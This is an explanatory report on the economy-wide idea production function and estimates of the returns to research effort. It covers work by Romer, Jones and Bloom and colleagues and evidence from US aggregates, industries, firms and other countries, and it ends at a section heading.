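# Estimating the returns to research effort in the economy-wide idea production function

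## What is an idea production function, and what are the returns to research?

An idea production function is an equation that relates how fast an economy's technology improves to the amount of research being done and the level of technology already reached. Economists use it to explain why living standards keep rising. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent or so a year for about 150 years (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Adding more machines per worker cannot sustain growth for that long, because each extra machine adds less to output than the one before it. Improvements in technology can sustain it, and the idea production function describes how much research a given improvement takes.

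### Ideas as inputs that many people can share

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that one person's use of them interferes with another's. A computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers. Jones contrasts this with the code for a spreadsheet program, which somebody writes once and a million workers can then run at the same time. Economists call such goods nonrival. Another example, from Jones (2019), *Paul Romer*, is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. The recipe can be used to treat any number of children without running out.

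*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) put this property at the centre of growth theory, and Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for the work. He imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. A second identical factory with another 100 workers would double the firm's output of storage without any new design work. If the firm had also doubled its design hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including design, would then more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

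Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas and does not shrink when more people share that stock. A country with twice as many workers needs twice as many machines to stay equally rich, but it can use the same ideas. So having more researchers can make everyone richer, though how much richer is an open question.

### Measuring technology and research

Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure the level of technology, written A, by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow worked out how to calculate TFP growth. He took the growth of output per worker, subtracted the part that growth in capital per worker could account for, and attributed the rest to technical improvement. According to *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory, the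 rest was 87.5 per cent of the rise in US output per worker between 1909 and 1949.

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes whatever the economist has left out or measured badly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that TFP estimates depend on choices such as how much growth to credit to schooling and how to split income between labour and capital. In his 2022 accounts for the United States, Jones starts with the 2 per cent annual growth in income per person since 1950. He credits about 0.5 percentage points to rising education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, which leaves 1.3 for TFP. He then subtracts 0.3, which he acknowledges is a rough guess, for a better matching of people to jobs, partly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. That leaves about 1 point for ideas. Applied work often skips the subtraction for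 job matching and treats all of TFP as technology.

Research effort, written R, can be measured by a headcount of researchers, but economists more often start from spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide US investment in research and development and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Without the division, a general pay rise for scientists would look like an increase in research.

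Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If a million researchers produce 2 per cent growth in one decade and two million produce 2 per cent in a later one, research productivity has halved, even though growth has not slowed. Because output is measured here as a percentage, Bloom and colleagues concede that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

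### The equation, term by term

The idea production function has the form

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the flow of new ideas, or the increase in technology per unit of time. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) on research effort measures crowding among people who work at the same time. Ten people searching a flat for a lost key will not find it ten times as fast as one person, because several of them will look in the same drawer. They would waste much less effort if they took turns and each told the next where they had looked. Research teams racing towards the same drug or chip design likewise duplicate work, and *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives this duplication as the reason to expect λ below 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5.

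Many papers write the exponent on existing technology, 1−β, as φ (phi). It captures the net effect of two opposing forces. The first is standing on shoulders, where past discoveries help researchers make new ones. A programmer who can download working map software will build a delivery app far sooner than one who has to draw the maps first. Romer compares an engineer of today with an equally educated one of a century earlier, and argues that today's engineer gets more done because she can use a hundred years of solved design problems. The second force is fishing out. In Jones's 2004 analogy, a pond holds only 100 fish, and each may be harder to catch than the last. If people find the most obvious ideas first, later researchers will have a harder time finding new ones. φ is positive when standing on shoulders outweighs fishing out, and negative when the reverse is true.

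It is easy to suppose that a positive φ rules out falling research productivity. It does not. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

With effort held fixed, a 1 per cent rise in technology lowers this growth rate, and so research productivity, by β per cent. Since β equals 1−φ, it is positive whenever φ is below 1. For example, if φ is 0.5, β is also 0.5. If technology then quadruples, each researcher adds twice as much to it per year as before, because the square root of four is two. But the stock of technology is four times as large, so its growth rate halves, and so does research productivity.

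The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" usually means that β is above zero. This is a weaker claim than φ being below zero, which would mean that even the absolute additions per researcher shrink as technology advances. If λ is below 1, crowding also lowers measured research productivity when more people do research at once, regardless of how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

### Growth in the long run

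Balanced growth is a path on which every variable grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of technology is θ R^λ A^(−β), and for it to stay constant, R^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Erdil and colleagues describe r as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs once both grow exponentially. On such a path, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of technology. At r = 0.5, cumulative effort has to double twice for technology to double once.

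If β is above zero, an economy that starts off this path moves towards it. When technology grows faster than r times the growth rate of effort, A^β grows faster than R^λ, so technology's growth rate falls. When technology grows more slowly than that, its growth rate rises.

Research effort can grow faster than the population for a time, as a country moves more of its people into research, but the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the long run, effort measured in people can grow only as fast as the population. This is the central result of *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), and models with this property are called semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which most of these models take as given.

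In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argues from rising education and research intensity that the US economy is far from its steady state. In his 2022 review, he illustrates the gap by assuming that r is one third, that ideas add 1 per cent a year to productivity, and that the labour force grows at 1 per cent a year. Research effort must then have grown at 3 per cent a year, with two of those three percentage points coming from a rising share of workers in research. If that share levelled off, the contribution of ideas would eventually fall to about a third of a per cent a year.

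### If the number of researchers stops rising

Romer's 1990 model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate of technology is then θR, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. With β above zero, as in Jones's 1995 model, a fixed number of researchers still advances technology without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

An expansion of research also has different effects in the two models. In Romer's model, multiplying the number of researchers by ten permanently multiplies the growth rate by ten, and steady growth in their number makes the growth rate rise without end. When β is above zero, a one-off expansion raises growth temporarily, after which technology is more advanced than it would otherwise have been but grows at the old rate. Economists call the permanent increase in the growth rate a growth effect and the lasting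 improvement in technology a level effect. A permanent research subsidy that enlarges the research workforce would therefore raise growth permanently only in Romer's model.

Romer wrote that linearity in A makes unbounded growth possible, so such growth is closer to an assumption of his model than a result of it. He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were petering out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were. Jones's 1995 paper gave a reason to doubt the assumption. *Draft for comment* quotes its figures, which show that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. Romer's equation implies that growth should have risen roughly fivefold over that period, but no comparable rise occurred.

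Jones's 2019 article adds a theoretical objection. If we assume that constant research effort yields constant percentage growth, growth would continue even if knowledge were rival, like machinery. Nonrivalry, the most important part of Romer's paper, would then not be essential to growth. It becomes essential when β is above zero, because growth in living standards then depends on more researchers adding to a stock of ideas that everyone can use.

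### A worked example

If λ = 1 and β = 3.1, then r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. This value of β is an estimate from aggregate US data that the next section examines.

If research effort grows at 4 per cent a year, technology grows at 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 per cent a year. At these rates, effort doubles roughly every 18 years, while technology takes more than 50 years to double.

If research effort stays at its current level instead of growing, the equation implies that annual growth in technology falls from 1.3 per cent to half that after about 25 years, and to less than 0.3 per cent after a century. Technology ends the century at about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with more than 3.6 times if growth had held at 1.3 per cent.

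Suppose instead that research effort rises tenfold, once and permanently, then resumes its 4 per cent growth from the higher base. Technology growth immediately rises to about 13 per cent, then falls to about 3.3 per cent after ten years and 1.9 per cent after 25, and continues falling towards 1.3 per cent. The level of technology ends up 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times as high as it would otherwise have been. Most of that gain comes in the first 25 years, by the end of which the multiple is about 1.8. The early growth rates are too high to take literally, since the equation includes no delay between a discovery and its use. With β = 0, the same jump in effort would also have raised growth from 1.3 to 13 per cent, but growth would then have kept rising in proportion to research effort.

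The table converts between the symbols, with λ = 1 throughout. For any other λ, r is the table's value multiplied by λ. For example, β = 3.1 and λ = 0.5 give an r of about 0.16. The last two columns show what happens when technology doubles and the number of researchers stays the same.

| φ | β | r | Flow of ideas per researcher | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no finite value | 2 times as high | unchanged |
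| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 0.5 times as high |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 times as high | 0.25 times as high |
| −2.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 times as high | 0.12 times as high |

If machines could do research, effort would no longer be tied to the number of people, and the income from better technology could pay for more research, which would improve technology again. The strength of this feedback loop depends heavily on r, which measures how much each increase in research effort eventually improves technology.

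## What does the aggregate record say about research productivity?

The simplest evidence on research productivity comes from comparing productivity growth with research effort across a whole economy. US growth has fluctuated around a roughly constant average for more than a century, while research effort has risen many times over. Charles Jones argued in 1995 that this pattern contradicts models in which β is zero. Bloom and colleagues later used the same comparison to estimate β.

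### Jones's tests

If a variable permanently affects the growth rate and has been rising for decades, growth should have been rising too. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) uses this reasoning to test growth models. When growth shows no lasting change, a model fits the data only if the variables that drive growth in it also show no lasting change, or if their movements happen to cancel out.

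Jones first had to show that growth lacks a trend. He imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is too high by only about 5 per cent of GDP. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 per cent from 1929 to 1987. He also finds, using statistical tests, that departures from average growth fade quickly, with roughly a quarter of any departure carrying over to the next year.

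The number of scientists and engineers in the United States rose fivefold between 1950 and 1987. Their numbers also rose in other countries, including Japan, where they went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Yet over the period Jones examines, TFP growth shows no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

Jones acknowledges that his growth estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The data are therefore consistent with a doubling of growth, but not with the fivefold rise that Romer's model implies, which would have taken growth from 1.8 per cent a year to about 9. As Abdih and Joutz (2006) point out, that prediction depends on existing knowledge strongly boosting new research, which means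 β = 0 in the idea production function. Allowing for crowding does not make the model fit either, because with β = 0 and λ = 0.5, five times as many researchers would still more than double the growth rate.

Jones considers whether something else could have held growth down while research pushed it up. He compares research with investment in machinery and other durable equipment, which an earlier group of models treated as the engine of growth. This investment rose from just over 4 per cent of US GDP in the early 1950s to just over 7 per cent in the late 1980s, again without a lasting rise in growth. Some other variable might conceivably have offset an increase of that size, but to offset the rise in research it would have had to grow exponentially for decades, and Jones finds it much harder to think of a candidate. He also considers the objection that ideas cross borders, so one country's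 growth may depend on research in another. But research effort rose in all four countries he examined, so pooling them leaves the upward trend in place.

Later data make US growth look slightly less constant. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) puts growth in income per person at 1.76 per cent a year between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23 per cent between 1929 and 2007. It attributes part of the difference to changes in measurement, including better price indices. Even if the whole half-point increase were real, it would be far too small to be consistent with a model in which growth rises in proportion to research.

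The test shows that β = 0 fits badly but doesn't identify an alternative. In the companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones proposes the semi-endogenous model, which keeps Romer's profit-seeking firms but sets β above zero.

### From research spending to an estimate of β

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing US investment in intellectual property by graduate earnings, and they call the result the effective number of researchers. Most of the investment is research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films.

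Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research as average TFP growth over each decade. They use estimates by the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for the private business sector from 1950 onwards. The official series treats research and other intellectual property as capital and subtracts its contribution to growth. Bloom and colleagues add that contribution back because it is part of what they want to measure.

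Research productivity here is TFP growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Between the 1930s and the period 2000–2014, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 per cent a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. At this rate research productivity halves every 13 or 14 years, so research effort has to double about that often to keep growth constant.

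The last step is to work out β. The calculation assumes λ = 1, so that research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows, and

β = rate of decline in research productivity / growth rate of technology

Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 in the version published in 2020. With research productivity falling 5.1 per cent a year, that corresponds to annual TFP growth of about 1.65 per cent. The estimate therefore implies that US technology became about 3.3 times as advanced between the mid-1930s and 2007, the midpoint of the last period, while the research needed for each percentage point of growth rose about fortyfold (3.3^3.1 ≈ 41).

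The summary table in the 2017 draft gives a higher β of 3.4 and a decline in research productivity of 5.3 per cent a year. The draft's text puts the decline at 5.1 per cent, which is also the rate implied by a 41-fold fall. The published value is better to use, but the discrepancy shows that small changes in either growth rate shift β noticeably.

The decline was also uneven. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it rose slightly in the 1990s when TFP growth recovered. Measured from the middle of each period, the decline since the 1980s was about 2.4 per cent a year, less than half the long-run average. By the same formula, β for those years would be below 3.1 as long as technology grew by more than about 0.8 per cent a year. A single β for the whole period therefore averages over years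 in which β may have differed considerably.

The last observation ends in 2014, so more recent growth could also change the estimate. If TFP growth in that final period had been twice as high with the same research effort, research productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 20 instead of 41, and β would be around 2.5 or a little lower, which is still far above zero. A continued slowdown would raise β, as Bloom and colleagues note when discussing Gordon's view that the strong growth of 1996–2004 was temporary.

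A more basic reason for caution is that when growth has little trend, dividing it by research effort gives roughly the inverse of the effort series. Anything that national accountants classify as intellectual property, including a film or a novel, raises measured effort and lowers measured research productivity, even if it was not made to improve technology. Reassuringly, a headcount gives a similar answer. The fivefold rise in US scientists and engineers that Jones reports works out at about 4.4 per cent a year, close to the 4.3 per cent that Bloom and colleagues find from spending over a longer period.

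### How much past growth came from temporary sources

Much of the past rise in research effort came from moving a larger share of workers into research. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones reports that this share roughly tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, and develops a way to calculate how much growth such shifts contribute. Fernald and Jones apply the method to 1950–2007.

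One estimate separates growth in output per hour into the contributions of capital, workers' skills and ideas, and assumes that ideas grew at a constant rate. Under that assumption, ideas grow r times as fast as research effort. The estimate puts annual growth at 1.61 per cent for ideas and 4.2 per cent for the number of researchers in the advanced countries, which gives r = 0.38. If λ = 1, β is about 2.6.

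Most of the gap between 2.6 and 3.1 seems to come from the assumption of constant growth. If we ignore the slowdown in Bloom and colleagues' TFP series and divide 4.3 per cent by 1.65 per cent, we also get 2.6. The comparison is rough, because the two papers cover different periods and Fernald and Jones define technology as raising the productivity of labour alone.

Research effort equals the share of people doing research (research intensity) multiplied by the population, so Fernald and Jones can divide the contribution of ideas between rising research intensity and population growth. The table compares their results with the accounts in Jones's 2022 review, which assumes that two-thirds of the growth in research effort came from rising intensity.

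| Source of growth, percentage points a year | Fernald and Jones: output per hour, 1950–2007 | Jones (2022): income per person since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Education and other worker skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Better matching of people to jobs | not separated out | 0.3 |
| Rising research intensity | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.4 | 0.3 |
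| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In both accounts, only the contribution from population can continue indefinitely. It accounts for about a fifth of growth in the 2014 paper and about a sixth in the 2022 review. The share of people doing research and the share in work both have an upper limit. Schooling could in principle keep rising as people live longer, but Fernald and Jones show that its growth slowed markedly for Americans born after 1950 and stopped for the most recent cohorts in their data.

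An economy can grow at 2 per cent for decades while the sources of that growth are being depleted, as long as schooling and research keep increasing fast enough. Fernald and Jones therefore warn against treating the past century and a half as evidence that the United States is on a balanced growth path. They do not know when growth would slow. Only a small share of workers do research, so that share could rise, and growth in research in China and India could postpone the slowdown for decades.

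Fernald and Jones's estimate that research intensity contributed 1.2 points is less certain than it looks in the table, because nobody observed how much growth the additional researchers caused. They assign all growth in ideas to research and then choose the value of r that makes research effort account for it. If some of that growth came from elsewhere, such as better management or learning on the job, both r and the true contribution of research intensity would be smaller. The 2022 review, for example, sets aside 0.3 points for better job matching, and its figure for research intensity is little more than half of Fernald and Jones's.

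### What the aggregate series can settle

The evidence against β = 0 is strong in the simplest model, where a single idea production function covers the whole economy. This evidence does not depend on a precise growth estimate or on a particular way of counting researchers.

The evidence for the exact value of β is much weaker, because two series that mostly follow smooth trends cannot separate β from λ. The estimate of 3.1 assumes λ = 1. If λ is 0.5, some of the measured fall in research productivity comes from crowding, and a β of about 1.8 fits the same average growth rates. The returns to research, r, change much less, from 0.32 to 0.28. Combining λ = 0.5 with β = 3.1 would count crowding twice.

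The estimates also describe only the levels of technology the economy has already passed through. Economists use a constant β partly because balanced growth requires it. Fernald and Jones sketch other possibilities, in which discovery becomes easier beyond some point, comes in waves as major new technologies appear, or eventually stops because no ideas remain. These could all look the same in the data so far.

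The aggregate record also cannot show why research productivity fell. Ideas may have become harder to find, but firms may also have directed more of their research towards protecting their market position, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers may also have spread out over more products. If the number of products had grown as fast as the number of researchers, research effort per product would not have changed, and research productivity for an individual product could have stayed constant even while the economy-wide figure fell by a factor of 41.

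## Does research productivity also fall within industries, firms and other countries?

Suppose an economy goes from 100 products to 1,000 and keeps 50 researchers on each. If every product still improves as fast as before, research productivity falls by a factor of ten for the economy as a whole but stays constant for each product. Several economists built growth models on this idea in the late 1990s, in response to Jones's aggregate evidence.

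National totals look the same whether ideas are getting harder to find or research is being spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity separately for computer chips, four crops, new drugs, three groups of diseases and individual firms, dividing a measure of progress in each case by the research effort behind it. If the growing number of products explained the whole aggregate decline, these ratios would be roughly constant, but nearly all of them fall.

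### Computer chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they add up R&D spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they use patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. They then divide the total by graduate earnings to get an effective number of researchers, which rose by a factor of 18.

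Since chip density grew no faster at the end of the period than at the start, research productivity fell by the same factor of 18. Over 43 years that is about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves research productivity roughly every ten years. With λ = 1, the difficulty parameter is

β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

This β is far below the 3.1 for the whole US economy, even though research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8 per cent a year against 5.1), because β measures the fall for each 1 per cent improvement in technology and chips improved much more. Chip density doubled about 21 times in 43 years, roughly a three-million-fold increase. Research productivity fell 18-fold over those doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, a β of 3.1 implies that each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for a given growth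 rate by 8.6.

The returns to research, r, are 35/6.8, or about 5, so each doubling of research effort accompanied about five doublings of chip density. When growth is constant, r does not depend on λ, because a lower λ reduces β in the same proportion. Returns this high are one reason computer hardware matters in arguments about automated research.

The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. If Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, research productivity falls only eightfold. If they count all the R&D of specialised chip firms but give half weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips, it falls 26-fold. Under these alternatives, β is between 0.14 and 0.22.

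The choice of output measure matters more. TFP in the US semiconductor industry grew by roughly 15 per cent a year, less than half as fast as transistor counts, and using TFP instead raises β to about 0.4. Transistor counts also leave out some improvements in chips. Clancy (2023), in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of research into energy efficiency.

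### Crops, drugs and diseases

The table shows the chip results alongside the other US cases. The β values come from *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which lists them for a research wage that grows one percentage point a year faster than graduate earnings. The values in the table are converted back to graduate earnings, so they are approximate. Figures in brackets use the alternative research input.

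| Case | Measure of output | Research input | Yearly fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Semiconductor R&D | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | TFP growth | Semiconductor R&D | 5.6% | 0.4 |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | TFP growth | US agricultural R&D | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed R&D (plus crop protection) | 9.9% (6.2%) | 7.1 (4.5) |
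| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed R&D (plus crop protection) | 7.3% (4.4%) | 6.4 (3.8) |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed R&D (plus crop protection) | 6.1% (3.3%) | 6.8 (3.7) |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed R&D (plus crop protection) | 3.4% (rise of 1.3%) | 2.5 (−1.0) |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Number approved | Drug-industry R&D | 3.5% | not defined |
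| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Scientific papers (clinical trials only) | 0.6% (5.1%) | not defined |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Scientific papers (clinical trials only) | 6.8% (10.1%) | not defined |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | Scientific papers (clinical trials only) | 3.7% (7.2%) | not defined |
| US listed firms, three decades | Growth in sales | The firm's R&D | 11.1% | 1.1 |
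| US listed firms, three decades | Growth in stock-market value | The firm's R&D | 9.2% | 0.9 |
| US listed firms, three decades | Growth in employment | The firm's R&D | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| US listed firms, three decades | Growth in sales per employee | The firm's R&D | 4.4% | 1.0 |

Crops, unlike chips, have a very high β because a large increase in research went with a small improvement in technology. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields of the four crops only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

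The estimates for single crops are rough. Adding research on crop protection (herbicides and pesticides) to seed research cuts the rise in corn research from 23-fold to about fivefold and β from 7.1 to 4.5. Spending data by crop exist only for scattered years, so Bloom and colleagues interpolate the missing years.

A simplified example from Clancy gives a much lower β for corn. US agricultural research as a whole was roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, while corn yields rose steadily from about 100 to 150 bushels an acre. The growth rate of yields therefore fell from about 1.5 per cent a year to 1.0 per cent. Technology improved by half while its growth rate fell by a third, which implies a β of 1. So β for corn could be anywhere from 1 to 7, depending on which research we think raised yields.

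For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output in absolute amounts. US life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, not by a steady percentage, so they count the years of life saved as deaths from a disease decline. For drugs they count approvals, which show little trend. Estimating β requires a percentage growth rate, so the table gives none for these cases. Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that changing the measure from case to case makes the results impossible to compare. But for medicine, the change makes a decline in research productivity harder to find, because when absolute gains per researcher shrink, percentage gains shrink even faster.

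Spending on individual diseases is hard to separate out, so the research input is the number of papers on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author changed little during the twentieth century, which supports using paper counts to measure research effort. Counts of papers reporting clinical trials are a more doubtful measure. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of these papers on cancer rose 14-fold, while the number of all cancer papers rose 3.5-fold. Some of that difference may reflect a growing preference for trials over other kinds of study. Using the clinical trial count, each cancer trial published in 1985 was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year for each trial published in 2006.

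### Individual firms

Chips, crops and medicine may not be typical, since Bloom and colleagues chose fields with good data. They also studied firms across many industries, using Compustat, a database of company accounts. They started with 15,128 listed firms that had reported R&D spending since 1980.

For each firm, they divide average growth over a decade by average research effort in the same decade, then compare one decade with the next. They use growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per employee as a proxy for new ideas. A firm's sales can rise because it improves an old product or invents a new one, so this method captures progress that a study of a single technology would miss. But sales can also rise without any improvement in technology, such as when a market expands or a rival fails. The firm-level β describes how research productivity changes as sales or employment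 grow, so we cannot compare it directly with the 3.1 for TFP.

A firm enters the sample only if it has at least three years of growth data in a decade, positive average growth in that decade, and data for two decades in a row. Bloom and colleagues also drop 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. Only 469 firms, about 3 per cent of the initial sample, meet these conditions for sales over three decades.

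This selection could exaggerate the decline. A successful firm often starts small, grows quickly and does little research, then becomes a large, slower-growing one with big laboratories. Its research productivity falls as it ages, even if new firms keep replacing old ones and ideas are no harder to find. This effect may be large in the chip data. Intel did 0.4 per cent of the semiconductor industry's research in 1971, and when Bloom and colleagues count only Intel's R&D, research productivity falls 347-fold instead of 18-fold.

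Exit could have the opposite effect. If firms close when their research becomes unproductive, the worst declines disappear from the data. Dropping decades with negative growth could bias the result either way, because it excludes both firms whose growth collapsed and firms that recovered from a slump. We should therefore put more weight on the direction of the firm-level results than on the average decline of around 10 per cent a year.

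US Census records avoid some of these problems. They cover private firms, start-ups and the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, and the law requires firms to answer the surveys. Bloom and colleagues studied about 1,300 manufacturing firms using the censuses from 1982 to 2012, and an essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes the decline in research productivity in US manufacturing as substantial. But measuring a change requires at least two observations of the same firm, so these data also leave out firms that close early.

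A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, uses a larger set of Census records. According to a summary by Coughter, it links them to patents and R&D spending from 1977 to 2021. The conclusion in its title challenges the use of firm growth as a stand-in for ideas. If researchers were as inventive as before but their inventions added less to sales, the ratio of sales growth to research would still fall.

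### Germany, China and Japan

The United States has led the world in technology since the Second World War, and its postwar growth was unusually fast, so a later decline in its research productivity might have been a return to normal. To check, Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same firm-level method to Germany and China.

The German data come from a yearly innovation survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017. Half of these firms have 31 employees or fewer, so the sample differs greatly from Compustat's. Participation is voluntary, and only between 230 and 1,317 firms have enough data for each calculation. The Chinese data cover 3,947 listed firms from 2001 to 2019, of which between 332 and 601 qualify. The table shows average annual percentage changes, giving more weight to firms that do more research.

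| Measure of output growth | Germany: research effort | Germany: research productivity | China: research effort | China: research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8 | −7.8 | +21.4 | −27.3 |
| Employment | +2.8 | −7.0 | +24.0 | −15.4 |
| Sales per employee | +1.5 | −2.4 | +21.0 | −23.1 |
| Sales of new products | +4.9 | −3.7 | not measured | not measured |
| Stock-market value | not measured | not measured | +21.2 | −29.3 |

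The German declines average 5.2 per cent a year, close to the 5.1 per cent for the US economy as a whole, but the causes may differ. Rising research effort accounts for most of the US fall but only about half of the German fall measured by sales. The rest of the German fall comes from slower sales growth, which weak demand could cause even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

China's average decline of 23.8 per cent a year would halve research productivity every three years. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating it, because the decline slowed to 7.3 per cent a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s. The share of firms doing R&D also rose from 40 to 91 per cent between the two decades. Many firms were building research departments from a very low base, and if some of their early research went unrecorded, the true decline was smaller. The paper does not report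 the average output growth needed to calculate β for either country.

In *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) measured research productivity by industry in Japan and other advanced countries between 1995 and 2015. They divided TFP growth by research input, as Bloom and colleagues did for the US economy, and compared the first decade with the second. Research productivity fell in many of the countries, but by different amounts in different industries. Japan's decline in manufacturing was milder than those in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but Japan did worst of the five in information services.

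Miyagawa and Ishikawa also report that research productivity in Japanese manufacturing remained positive. This means only that TFP was still growing, so research productivity could still have fallen. Two decades is a short period for such a comparison, and the second decade includes the financial crisis, which probably reduced TFP growth for reasons unrelated to research. In a later essay, Miyagawa finds that research productivity in Japan was lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s, when the crisis began.

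### Where the decline is small or absent

Cotton is the only case in the first table where research productivity rose, and only when the research input included crop protection. That input grew 1.7-fold in four decades, compared with more than sevenfold for soybeans. For all cancers, research productivity fell by only 0.6 per cent a year when the input is all scientific papers. Cancer research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards, so the later decline was steeper than the average.

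New drug approvals for a given amount of research fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 they were down fivefold from 1970. Counting approvals treats every drug as equally important, so it cannot show whether the drugs approved during the recovery were as valuable as earlier ones.

Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity rose in 12 per cent of the 469 listed firms in the three-decade sample and changed by less than 1 per cent a year in another 4 per cent. Among the 149 firms with four decades of data, it rose in 15 per cent. Some firms would show a rise by luck even if research productivity were falling in every firm, because sales growth fluctuates for many reasons.

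Most of the small declines in research productivity occur where research effort grew slowly, as we would expect when output growth has little trend. Wheat is an exception. Research on wheat, including crop protection, only doubled between 1969 and 2009, but yield growth roughly halved, so research productivity fell almost fourfold.

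## Could the measured decline come from something other than harder ideas?

US research productivity, the ratio of growth to research effort, has fallen by 5.1 per cent a year since the 1930s. The estimate of β = 3.1 comes from attributing this whole fall to the rise in technology. But the ratio would also fall if official statistics missed part of the growth, if newer researchers were less able than earlier ones, or if good ideas took longer to reach the market.

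β is the rate of decline divided by TFP growth, which is about 1.65 per cent a year. Each percentage point of the decline that comes from something other than harder ideas therefore lowers β by about 0.6. The table shows the effect on r, assuming λ = 1 and TFP growth as measured.

| Part of the yearly decline with another cause | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 percentage point | 2.5 | 0.40 |
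| 2 percentage points | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 3 percentage points | 1.3 | 0.79 |

Other causes would have to explain about 3.5 of the 5.1 points before r reached 1.

### Equal steps or equal percentages

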